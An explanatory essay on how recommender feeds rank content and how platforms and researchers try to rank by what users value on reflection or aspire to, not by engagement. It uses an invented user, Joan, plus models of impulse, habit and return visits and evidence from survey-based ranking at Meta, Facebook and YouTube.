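# Recommender Systems That Serve Aspirations Rather Than Engagement

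## How feeds are ranked and which preferences they could serve

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large set to show a particular person, and puts them in order. Recommender systems produce YouTube's home page, the X timeline and the rows of films on Netflix. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query. Amazon launched the first large and widely known one in the late 1990s, which suggested products that other buyers of the same item had also bought. Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies came to depend on recommenders only in the 2010s, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

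Most recommenders choose items by predicting *engagement*, which covers anything a person does with an item, such as clicking, liking, sharing or watching it. Some researchers and companies have tried to rank instead by what people value when they stop to think about it, or by what they hope to come to value. These proposals are hard to judge without knowing how recommenders rank items now and the several things "preference" can mean.

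### The pipeline

Examining every item closely each time somebody opens an app would take too much computation, so engineers build large recommenders as a series of filters, starting with those that need the least computation. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a common design with four stages, based on company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) lists the same four.

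The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. This usually happens once for all users, and every later stage is personalized.

Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool, which can hold billions of items on a large platform, to roughly 500 that the user might want. Speed matters more than accuracy at this stage. On platforms where people follow accounts, the candidates are mostly new posts from those accounts. On others, a small model picks the candidates, and engineers sometimes train it to imitate the larger model used later. X (2026) does both in the code it released in May, where one source supplies recent posts from followed accounts and another searches the whole network. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for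 every post, and the search selects the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

In the third stage, ranking, a model that uses more computation scores each remaining candidate, and the system sorts the candidates by score. The model scores each item separately, so the top of the list may hold ten posts about the same scandal. Re-ranking, the last stage, fixes this by considering the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with capping the number of similar videos in a given stretch of the list. The motive is partly commercial, because a monotonous feed may hold attention today but drive people away over a year.

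### The value model

The formula that produces the score is the *value model*. At its core is a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do, and the predictions come from models that learn from past behaviour, mainly by looking at how similar users treated similar posts. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on authenticity and filtering, prints the simplified version that Thorburn and colleagues use as an illustration:

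Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this item if it appears, and the other Pr terms work the same way. Dwell time is how long the user spends on the item. The first four terms measure engagement. The last three estimate something about the item itself, which is why Thorburn and colleagues write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Real formulas are longer. X's current one, for example, combines fifteen predicted actions, with negative weights on blocking, muting and reporting. X has removed nearly all its hand-written relevance rules, so its ranking is about as close to pure engagement as a large platform's gets. It still filters out spam and violence and lowers the scores of authors who appear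 repeatedly.

There is no settled method for choosing the weights. Companies set some by judgement, personalise others, and tune others by algorithm toward a larger goal such as *retention*, meaning whether people keep coming back over weeks or months. Even a change of layout can make the weights less suitable. If a designer enlarges the like button, people press it more readily, so a like becomes less informative. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop with people from seven platforms and found no consensus on how to estimate the weights that would maximise retention. Experiments would have to be large and long, and existing usage data mix the effect of the ranking with hidden differences between users.

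The same authors distinguish four levels at which a company may be said to "maximise" something. The company as a whole may aim to increase daily active users. A team may have six to twelve months to improve some measure, which it checks against a *holdout group* of users who stay on the old system. A new feature has to pass a trial of a week or two. The lowest level is the terms in the value model. A company can therefore aim for retention overall while its value model counts likes and minutes.

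The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a practical reason for putting engagement at the core of ranking. Every item shown yields immediate feedback on whether the user engaged with it, whereas nobody can trace a user's contentment months later to a single post. Ranking by engagement also seems to keep people on the platform longer. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to roughly chronological feeds in 2020, the time those users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this comparison somewhat overstates the effect of ranking by engagement, because the normal feeds also include many other terms.

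Some of those other terms are good for business even though they give up some clicks. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, which mainly meant weaker suppression of clickbait and of pages that exist to carry advertisements. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. But a quality score of this kind is the same for every viewer, so it doesn't reflect how a particular viewer would like to spend her evenings.

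### A gossip clip and a drawing lesson

Joan, an invented user, watches celebrity gossip clips most nights and wishes she could learn to draw. A gossip clip and a short drawing lesson have reached the ranking stage. The numbers below are also invented. The weights come from the simplified formula, dwell time is in minutes, and neither item incurs a penalty.

| Term | Weight | Clip: prediction | Clip: points | Lesson: prediction | Lesson: points |
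|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Expected minutes | 4 | 0.8 | 3.20 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Score | | | 3.62 | | 2.13 |

The clip scores 1.49 points higher than the lesson. Watching time accounts for 1.20 of those points, and it makes up 88% of the clip's score and 94% of the lesson's. The lesson would tie if Joan were expected to watch it for 0.87 minutes instead of 0.5. The clickbait penalty could reverse the order if the clip's estimated chance of being clickbait were 15% or more, but a gossip clip that delivers what it promises isn't clickbait, so the penalty shouldn't apply.

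Joan is lucky that the lesson was among the candidates. If candidate generation had relied on similarity to her history, it might have excluded the lesson before scoring, and no change to the value model would have brought it back.

### What Joan prefers

Joan's *revealed preference* is the one an observer infers from what she does. She watched the clip while the lesson was also on her screen, so the observer concludes that she prefers the clip.

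Economists made this inference respectable. In the 1870s, the founders of modern demand theory explained buying by pleasure, which nobody could observe. By the 1930s their successors assumed only that people rank options as better or worse, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* summarises the core of the theory as a rule of consistency, under which someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not. The theory appealed to economists because choices are observable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, most of them nonetheless did not fully adopt Samuelson's approach and continued to treat preferences as states of mind. The habit of trusting behaviour over people's own ratings is still strong in recommender design. Brown adopts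 the anthropologist Nick Seaver's description of this habit as an inheritance from behaviourism, the school of psychology that accepted only observable conduct as evidence.

It is harder to infer what people want from their behavior on a feed than from their purchases. A shopper who buys one thing gives up another and usually knows it, while Joan only stops scrolling. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. The user might enjoy such videos, have found this one merely eye-catching, think the whole genre a waste of time, have been hate-watching, or have looked up because a spouse was talking. The log would be identical in every case. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2018 post, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, that people on Facebook engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they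 don't like the content".

An older objection, which the economist Amartya Sen developed in the 1970s, applies even to deliberate choices. People act from habit, tradition and moral commitment as well as from concern for their own good. Satisfying preferences therefore needn't leave anyone better off if "preference" means whatever lies behind a choice, and choices are poor evidence of preferences if the word means a judgement about one's own welfare. The usual defence of recommenders depends on both meanings at once. It holds that the system estimates what users prefer, and that giving them what they prefer makes them better off. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, describe this as the dominant story in the literature and conclude that recommender systems lack a coherent normative foundation.

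The obvious alternative is to ask people what they want. A *stated preference* is one that a person reports when asked. Joan, for example, says she would like more drawing and less gossip. But there are good reasons to doubt such reports. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford gives the example of people who say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger. Stafford thinks economists are partly right to distrust what people say. Joan may simply like the idea of being someone who draws. Even sincere answers have limits. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns against replacing behaviour with self-report, because people often know that they prefer one thing to another without knowing how they came to prefer it. It suggests using both, along with other signs such as search queries.

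Answers also depend on the question. Joan may honestly say the clip when asked at eleven at night which of the two videos she wants to watch now, but she says the lesson when asked which she would *ideally* want to watch. The second answer is her *ideal preference*, which is what a person says they would ideally want rather than what they actually want now. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) starts from the conflict between ideal and actual preferences, which some economic models treat as a contest between an impulsive self and a more far-sighted one.

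People can state an ideal preference without much thought. A *reflective preference* is one that a person reaches by considering their goals, their values and how they spend their time. To elicit it, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, suggest showing people a summary of what the system recommended to them over the past month and how they used it, giving them time to think, and then asking how well it matches their goals. Suppose Joan's summary shows fourteen hours of gossip clips and ten minutes of drawing. She might resolve to draw on two evenings a week. Or she might notice that the clips are what she and her sister talk about on the phone, and that the wish to draw was mostly her mother's. People who reflect do not always choose the self-improving option, and a system that assumed they did would follow its designers' preferences instead of Joan's.

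Philosophers sometimes go further and consider the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no mistakes in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out what those preferences would be. Joan can at least arrive at her reflective preference and report it.

People also have preferences about their preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022) call these *meta-preferences* and sort them into a grid. For example, Joan enjoys gossip but wishes she didn't, so gossip is a guilty pleasure for her. The grid also includes "guilty hatred", a dislike that someone would rather not have.

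### Serving a wish and acquiring one

If Joan already wants to draw, her recommender's designers need to find that out and give her wish some weight in the value model. In the example, any bonus above 1.49 points puts the lesson first. Joan doesn't need to change, although her beliefs might if she learns that the lesson exists or that a beginner can follow it.

Joan's wish might instead be less developed. She has admired a friend's sketchbook and thinks it would be good to be able to draw, but she has never tried it for long, and half an hour of shading cubes bores her. In Ashton and Franklin's terms, the cubes are a guilty hatred. Her behaviour counts against recommending the lesson. Her stated and ideal preferences favour drawing in general but don't show which lessons are worth the tedium, since she can't yet tell a good exercise from a bad one. Reflection doesn't add much either, because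 she can only reflect with the values she has now, and she doesn't yet value the pleasure that a practised draughtsman takes in a line. Learning to draw would be a case of *aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard's term for the gradual, purposeful effort to acquire a value one does not yet fully hold.

If underlying preferences can change, a recommender that helps Joan acquire a taste alters what she values, as well as informing her about how to get it. Some theorists hold that these preferences stay fixed while beliefs change. On their view, Joan has always had a taste for good drawing and is only learning how to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites several kinds of evidence against this view, including that adults no longer enjoy what they enjoyed as children. It also argues that the idea of refining a taste makes little sense unless preferences really change.

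An ordinary feed may also shape users' tastes, without anyone intending it. Someone shown gossip for years, for example, may come to like it. Platforms show people unfamiliar material partly to learn whether they will like it, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay observes that this may lead users to develop new interests.

Success is also harder to check when a designer helps to form a new wish instead of serving an existing one, because the standard for judging the result changes along with the person's preferences. Joan would call the cubes dull in January, but by December she might call them the best thing the feed ever showed her. She might give the same praise if the system had worn her down. Ashton and Franklin argue that we cannot tell a welcome change in someone's preferences from a manipulative one by tracing what caused it, and that we can only do so by learning what the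 person wanted their preferences to be.

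## Models that separate impulse from lasting value

Platforms log nearly everything people do but get far less data from surveys, so it would be very useful to identify lasting value from the logs alone. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

The best-known model comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping someone would take it away. They assume the platform wants to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from greed.

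### Two selves in one session

The model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and it treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. The user goes through a feed one item at a time. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *Value* (v̄) is the average benefit that system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
- The *outside option* (W) is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the time one item takes.
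- *Span* (q) is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *Moreishness* (p) is the probability that an item hooks system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A session has two phases. During the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v̄ − W. In the second phase system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs W, because the user gains nothing from it and could have been elsewhere. Adding the phases gives the expected utility S and the expected session length T:

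E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It anticipates the second phase and does not open the app if E[S] would be negative.

Suppose Joan's feed has a value of 3, a span of 0.5 and an outside option of 1, and engineers gradually make it more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Joan's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
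| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

Engineers who saw only the middle column would see engagement triple and then fall to zero. When only moreishness varies, the content that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility. But longer sessions can also be good for the user, so engineers can't tell from session length alone whether a change has helped. If they had kept moreishness at zero and raised the span to 0.8, Joan's sessions would also have grown to five items, but her utility would have been 10 instead of 1.

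### When engagement is a fair guide

Some moreishness can be worth having, since what hooks people is often enjoyable too. If an item's value rises steadily from 3 to 4 as moreishness goes from 0 to 1, and the other numbers stay the same, the best feed for Joan has a moreishness of about 0.29. Her sessions keep getting longer up to about 0.85, where her utility is back to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when maximising engagement goes wrong, the content it selects is either more moreish than the content that is best for the user, or has a longer span and a lower value. The second failure doesn't require impulsiveness. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough, and a platform could easily do this to someone who wants to draw.

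They also prove that maximising engagement does little harm if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If moreishness never exceeds α, and every value lies within β of some v₀, the user loses at most

2β × E[T] + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where E[T] is the session length under the content that is best for her. Take v₀ = 3, β = 0.1 and a session of two items, which would give Joan a utility of about 4. If moreishness stays below 0.05, she loses at most 0.56. If it can reach 0.5, the limit rises to 3.5, so the theorem guarantees her almost nothing.

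A platform needs evidence besides session length to tell which situation it is in. One source is the number of people who visit. People differ in what else they could be doing, so longer sessions combined with a shrinking audience suggest moreish content. Another source is how viewing changes when the design changes. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

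Suggested breaks can test for moreishness as well as counter it. Suppose that one item in ten is a break that tempts nobody, has no value and doesn't reduce system 2's interest. At a moreishness of 0.75, the breaks shorten Joan's sessions from 5 items to 4.3 and raise her utility from 1 to 1.7. At zero moreishness, they have little effect, lowering her utility from 4 to 3.8. But the platform has to assume how breaks affect people, because it can't learn this from the data alone.

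The size of the audience is an informative signal only because system 2 decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users don't change, and leave how habits form to future work.

### Reading value from return visits

In that model, a user either visits or doesn't. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the frequency of visits rise and fall. Its intuition, developed largely at Meta, is that a worthwhile session makes people more likely to return long afterwards, while a session that merely leaves them wanting more has only a short-term effect.

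They express this as a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate of visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over all past visits t′, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past sessions. Each session leads to an average of α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through utility. β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which impulse and utility fade, and the model assumes that impulse fades faster. In most of the simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. With these values, if α₁ and α₂ are equal, impulse contributes four times as much as utility immediately after a visit, but one unit of time later utility contributes five times as much as impulse.

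The α terms depend on what the user saw. A list of numbers describes each item, and each user has two lists, one for what attracts her on impulse and one for what benefits her. The better the items in a session match one of her lists, the larger the corresponding α. An algorithm searches for the lists and fading speeds that make the recorded visit times most probable. The platform can then rank items only by how well they match the list for what benefits her.

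Agarwal and colleagues prove that both lists can be recovered from enough data if the two effects fade at different speeds, the sessions vary enough, and what the user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before. The last condition is hard to meet in real feeds, because they adjust after every visit.

The only tests so far use synthetic data that the same model generated. In these tests, ranking by both lists together, as a stand-in for engagement, roughly halved the user's utility even when the lists conflicted only slightly. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the algorithm could not separate the lists. Good estimates also required a lot of data. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take a real person about 140 years at twenty sessions a day. The paper suggests pooling data from similar users, but a platform that did this would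 be treating them as one person.

I would put more weight on a different problem.

 

The model separates a pull that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but equating the slow one with utility is an assumption. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep returning while their goals go unmet, and they leave long-term addiction out of the model. The model could also undervalue useful content. An excellent drawing lesson might send Joan to her sketchbook for a week, and her absence would count against the lesson.

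### Anchoring behaviour to one trusted signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020), Milli, Belli and Hardt treat value as a hidden quantity that many behaviours reflect imperfectly, much as psychologists treat intelligence, rather than dividing the user in two. They give value a definite meaning by tying it to one behaviour they trust, the anchor. On Twitter, they chose use of the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on an item they value.

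A simplified example with invented numbers shows how presses of one button can be used to estimate whether other actions indicate value. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then they didn't value a tenth of those notifications. A reply therefore indicates value with a probability of 90%, and this estimate doesn't require anyone to choose a weight for replies.

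The full method makes three assumptions about the anchor. It must carry information about value regardless of what else the user did, and it must not influence the user's other behaviours. Pressing it must also indicate the same thing about value whether or not the user opened the item first.

Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of Twitter's algorithmic notifications, with data from millions of users. They started from an even chance that a user valued a notification. One version of the model implied that clicking on a notification made it less likely that the user valued it. The reason was that people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, so presses of the button cluster among the opened ones. Allowing for this link changed the estimates drastically:

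| Behaviour | Probability of value, ignoring the link | Probability of value, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingering over 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

Some of the corrected figures are hard to believe. The paper's introduction mentions people who reply because they are angry, yet a reply scores 0.932. Lingering scores higher, although people also linger on things they dislike, as in Brown's example.

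Engagement can also influence the estimate of value through one step of the method. To work out how often people click on things they value, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones that its algorithm chose. They assumed that none of the random ones had value and that half of the chosen ones did. They acknowledge that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, clicking would look like a sign of value. Their only check was whether the results fitted expectations, such as a retweet counting for more than a click. They suggest comparing the results with survey answers but didn't do so.

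The choice of anchor matters just as much. Milli and colleagues rejected the "favorite" button because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" is also imperfect. Joan is unlikely to press it on a gossip clip she is enjoying at eleven at night, even if she regrets the habit, and she might well press it on the shading cubes.

### Habit also brings people back

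Habit is a problem for both methods, because a habitual user may act in much the same way whatever the feed offers. *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use* tested this directly by having 320 people scroll through prepared sets of tweets. Less habitual scrollers were more likely to linger on especially rewarding tweets, while habitual scrollers were relatively unaffected by how interesting a tweet was. Habitual scrollers' behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what they value, and they supply a large share of the data because they scroll so often.

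Other researchers have fitted models of habit to records of posting. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, adapted a model from research on how animals learn from rewards. They found that a mixture of reward learning and habit accounted for posting by 2,696 Twitter users, some of them in a preregistered replication. Sero and Lindström (2026), in *Habit, Reward, and Social Learning In Online Posting Behaviour*, found both, along with the influence of other people's posts, in 3.3 million Bluesky posts by 500 users. Posting is easier to study than scrolling because it earns likes, which researchers can count as rewards.

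For scrolling itself, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, borrow an idea from economics, that past consumption of an addictive good makes present consumption more rewarding. Their equation is

utility = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is a discounted sum of earlier watching in the same session. A positive w means earlier watching strengthens the pull of the current video. Xu and colleagues found a positive w among 10,000 volunteers on one short-video platform and 1,411 users of another, the Chinese app Kuaishou. They call this pattern addiction and estimate it lasts 5 to 7 minutes before fatigue sets in. They found almost no such effect on the shopping site Taobao.

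That is a strong word for the evidence. "Utility" in this equation is the predicted chance of a click plus the fraction of the video watched, so the equation largely uses one measure of watching to predict another. The discount is also so steep that about nine-tenths of the weight in T falls on a single video. A feed that adapts during a session to what the viewer is in the mood for could also produce a positive w.

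*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose habits also influence whether they use the platform at all. Each user scores an action by how rewarding it has been in the past and by planning through its consequences, then acts on a weighted average of the two scores. When most content was addictive, a recommender rewarded for every accepted recommendation led most users into overuse. Unlike Joan in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, who quits, these users stayed. Adding a second module, rewarded when users stayed away, reduced the overuse, but many users eventually left altogether. Training both modules on every interaction kept more users at moderate use. The simulation shows that habit can keep people on a platform that harms them, but not how often this happens.

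*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) offers a general explanation without new experiments. It defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between what algorithms do well, predicting observable behaviour, and the human goals those predictions should serve. Lerman traces the mismatch to three mechanisms. First, quick reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered judgements, so algorithms learn mostly from them. Second, recommendations influence the behaviour that supplies the next round of training data. Third, across millions of users, these loops can produce large effects that nobody intended. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman cites, ranking songs by past downloads made a few songs dominate. Songs' popularity varied widely between identical settings, and quality predicted it poorly. The second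 mechanism makes return visits less reliable as evidence of value, since the feed may have created the habit that brings people back.

Return visits do respond to quality in large groups over long periods. When Facebook weakened the quality terms in some users' feeds, those users were less active two years later. It is much harder to tell whether one person's visits respond to quality. A platform could make Joan's feed duller for a fortnight and see whether she came less often. If she kept coming, she would probably be coming out of habit. If she stopped, the platform would know that she had been coming for the gossip, but not whether she was glad of it.

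## Surveys of whether time was well spent

A platform can ask Joan whether she was glad she spent an evening on gossip, rather than guess from her logs. Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at Google, did more than any other campaigner to popularise this way of judging technology. In 2013 he wrote a set of slides about how small features such as push notifications and infinite scroll add up to enormous distraction. Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* recounts how the slides spread through the company and started that movement.

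Harris wanted companies to change what they count as success. His favourite example was Couchsurfing, a website that matches travellers with people who offer a free place to sleep. Amara's *What does it mean to spend our time well?*, a transcript of Harris's TED talk, describes a measure the site introduced in 2007. Couchsurfing estimated how many hours a guest and a host had spent together, asked both afterwards how good the experience had been, and subtracted the time they had spent on the website. Harris imagined a similar measure for a social network for cooks, which would count the cooking nights it led to and the articles people were glad they had read, and subtract the scrolling they hadn't liked. A similar drawing platform would count the good hours Joan spent drawing with a pencil and subtract her hours on the app.

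### Facebook's change of goal

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions". The news feed would favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands (Fortune, 2018). Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook (TechCentral, 2018). By the end of the month Facebook reported that changes to the feed had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day. This was two minutes per daily user, or roughly 5% of the time people spent there (TheWrap, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Says More Changes Are Coming to News Feed*, 2018).

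Facebook adopted the spirit of the campaign more than its method. Harris had proposed asking people whether their time was well spent, while Facebook set out to increase interaction, which is still a behavior. Stray and colleagues call meaningful social interactions "an explicit proxy for well-being", but the proxy was doubtful for some subjects. Internal analyses, later leaked, found that the political and health posts with the most engagement tended to be of low quality. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed.

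Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that Facebook had published no results from the change. Some have since come out in leaked documents, which Cunningham and colleagues collect. In a 2018 test, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% under the new ranking. If 20% of users had given the top answer before, 20.1% would have given it after. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a holdout group that had gone without it for six months.

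In April 2019, Axios's *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* reported Harris's new view that technology was degrading people as well as wasting their time.

### Predicting answers that nobody gave

Platforms use a narrower version of Harris's question in *item-level surveys*, where they ask users about one particular item. Facebook and Instagram have asked "Is this post worth your time?" and YouTube has asked "What did you think of this video?" Because no platform could ask everyone about every item, platforms ask a small random sample and train a model to predict how the rest would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues were already doing this.

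Surveys that sample users at random have an advantage over clicks and likes, most of which come from a small fraction of users, and over buttons such as "See less often", which few people press and some press strategically to influence what others see. Survey answers can also contradict behaviour. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has found that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind.

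Meta (2026) describes the procedure for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day, Meta surveys viewers in randomly chosen sessions, asking, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Engineers give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, then group the answers into two categories, favourable and unfavourable. A small model learns to predict the category, using inputs that include the main ranking model's predictions of behaviour such as liking and watching. The probability it produces for each viewer and video becomes one more term in the value model. Meta also uses these predictions earlier, when finding candidate videos, so survey answers can help a video that might otherwise have been excluded because it was too unlike what the viewer had watched before.

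Suppose that 70% of people like Joan would call the drawing lesson worth their time, and 30% would say the same of the gossip clip. If the survey term has a weight of w, the lesson scores 2.13 + 0.7w and the clip 3.62 + 0.3w. The lesson ranks higher once w exceeds about 3.7. At a weight of 4, it scores 4.93 against the clip's 4.82. That weight is reasonable, since the formula already gives 4 points for every expected minute of watching. A video that was certain to be worth Joan's time would gain as much as one that held her for an extra minute.

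The calculation assumes that the platform knows the 70% and the 30%. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. If half of all answers are favourable and the predictions are well calibrated, a correlation of 0.2 means that a typical prediction is about ten percentage points from 50%. The model might then give the lesson 60% and the clip 40%, and the weight would have to exceed 7.5 for the lesson to rank above the clip. Some of this weakness is unavoidable because people with the same tastes still answer differently. If every video were like one of Joan's two, even a model that predicted the true percentages exactly would reach a correlation of only 0.4.

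Meta's figures for Reels are better, though hard to compare. When its older rules of thumb identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. The survey model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its favourable predictions were still wrong.

### Results from live feeds

Even rough predictions can change what many people see. In 2020 Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content for 15 days, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook had not asked respondents whether the posts were true, but their answers evidently carried some information about quality, at least for politics, where the most engaging posts are often poor.

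In 2024 there was no clear public evidence that using surveys also brings people back, although several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Meta has since published some evidence. It tested the Reels model on more than 10 million users and found that high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are not very surprising, because the model had learned to predict answers to the same survey question. The rise in engagement is more informative, since a company might have feared a fall. Meta says that retention also improved, but not by how much.

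*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a second disclosure from Meta, compares different survey questions. The researchers surveyed people in 18 countries on a large, unnamed platform. Each question appeared straight after a randomly chosen video, even if the person had skipped it. The researchers used four weeks of past activity, that day's behaviour and other data to predict whether each person would return the next day, then checked whether adding the person's answer made the prediction more accurate.

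| Survey answer added to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely or unlikely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

The first question drew 76,263 answers, so the lack of any improvement is unlikely to come from too little data. Whether someone found a video worth their time seems to add almost nothing to the platform's existing data about whether they will visit the next day. The question can still be useful for learning what people value, since it would add little if it merely duplicated retention. The result covers only one answer about one video and a single day, so a feed full of worthwhile videos could still keep people for years.

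Asking people whether they will return also measures something different from asking whether a video was worth their time, and the difference depends on the subject. For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself projects, the two answers had a correlation of 0.69. For celebrities, technology and fashion, the correlation was 0.51, and the intention to return followed interest more closely than worth. Replacing "Was this worth your time?" with "Will you come back for more?" would probably change little for drawing lessons, but it could favor gossip considerably more.

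Bakhshi and colleagues chose the question about returning and used it cautiously in the ranking. A video gets a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 76%, and a penalty if it is below 38%, which grows as the chance falls. Videos in between keep their scores. With Joan's percentages, the lesson at 70% would miss the bonus, and the clip at 30% would receive a small penalty, probably too small to change the order. In a 14-day test, the rule reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6% and increased sessions per user by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large as that increase. The researchers acknowledge that a test this short can't establish long-term value to users.

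### Wording, bunching and timing

Small changes to a question can produce quite different answers. Workshop participants had often found that people answered differently when asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger others. Asking whether they liked a post and whether it was good for the world also gave different results. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

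Answers also bunch at the top of the scale. Several participants said it was hard to get anything other than a 4 or a 5 out of five, and "worth your time" is a low bar for a video that lasts under a minute. Suppose 90% of people like Joan gave the lesson a 4 or 5, and 85% gave the clip a 4 or 5. The survey weight would then have to reach about 30 for the lesson to rank above the clip, and small prediction errors could easily reverse the order. To address this, YouTube made most of the options positive, with a scale that ran from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

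Survey answers are also scarce. Meta collects thousands a day for Reels, a tiny number compared with the likes and viewing times it records. Some platforms found that the same model predicted well for one kind of content and badly for another, giving cats and politics as an example. People with an unusual hobby might give too few answers for the model to learn what they find worthwhile.

Meta surveys people immediately after a video, which helps them remember it but hardly encourages reflection. That is also too early to find out whether a drawing lesson led someone to draw. The dating app Hinge waits longer and uses its "We Met" feature to ask people how their offline dates went, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes. Couchsurfing did something similar. A video platform could likewise ask Joan a month later whether she had drawn anything.

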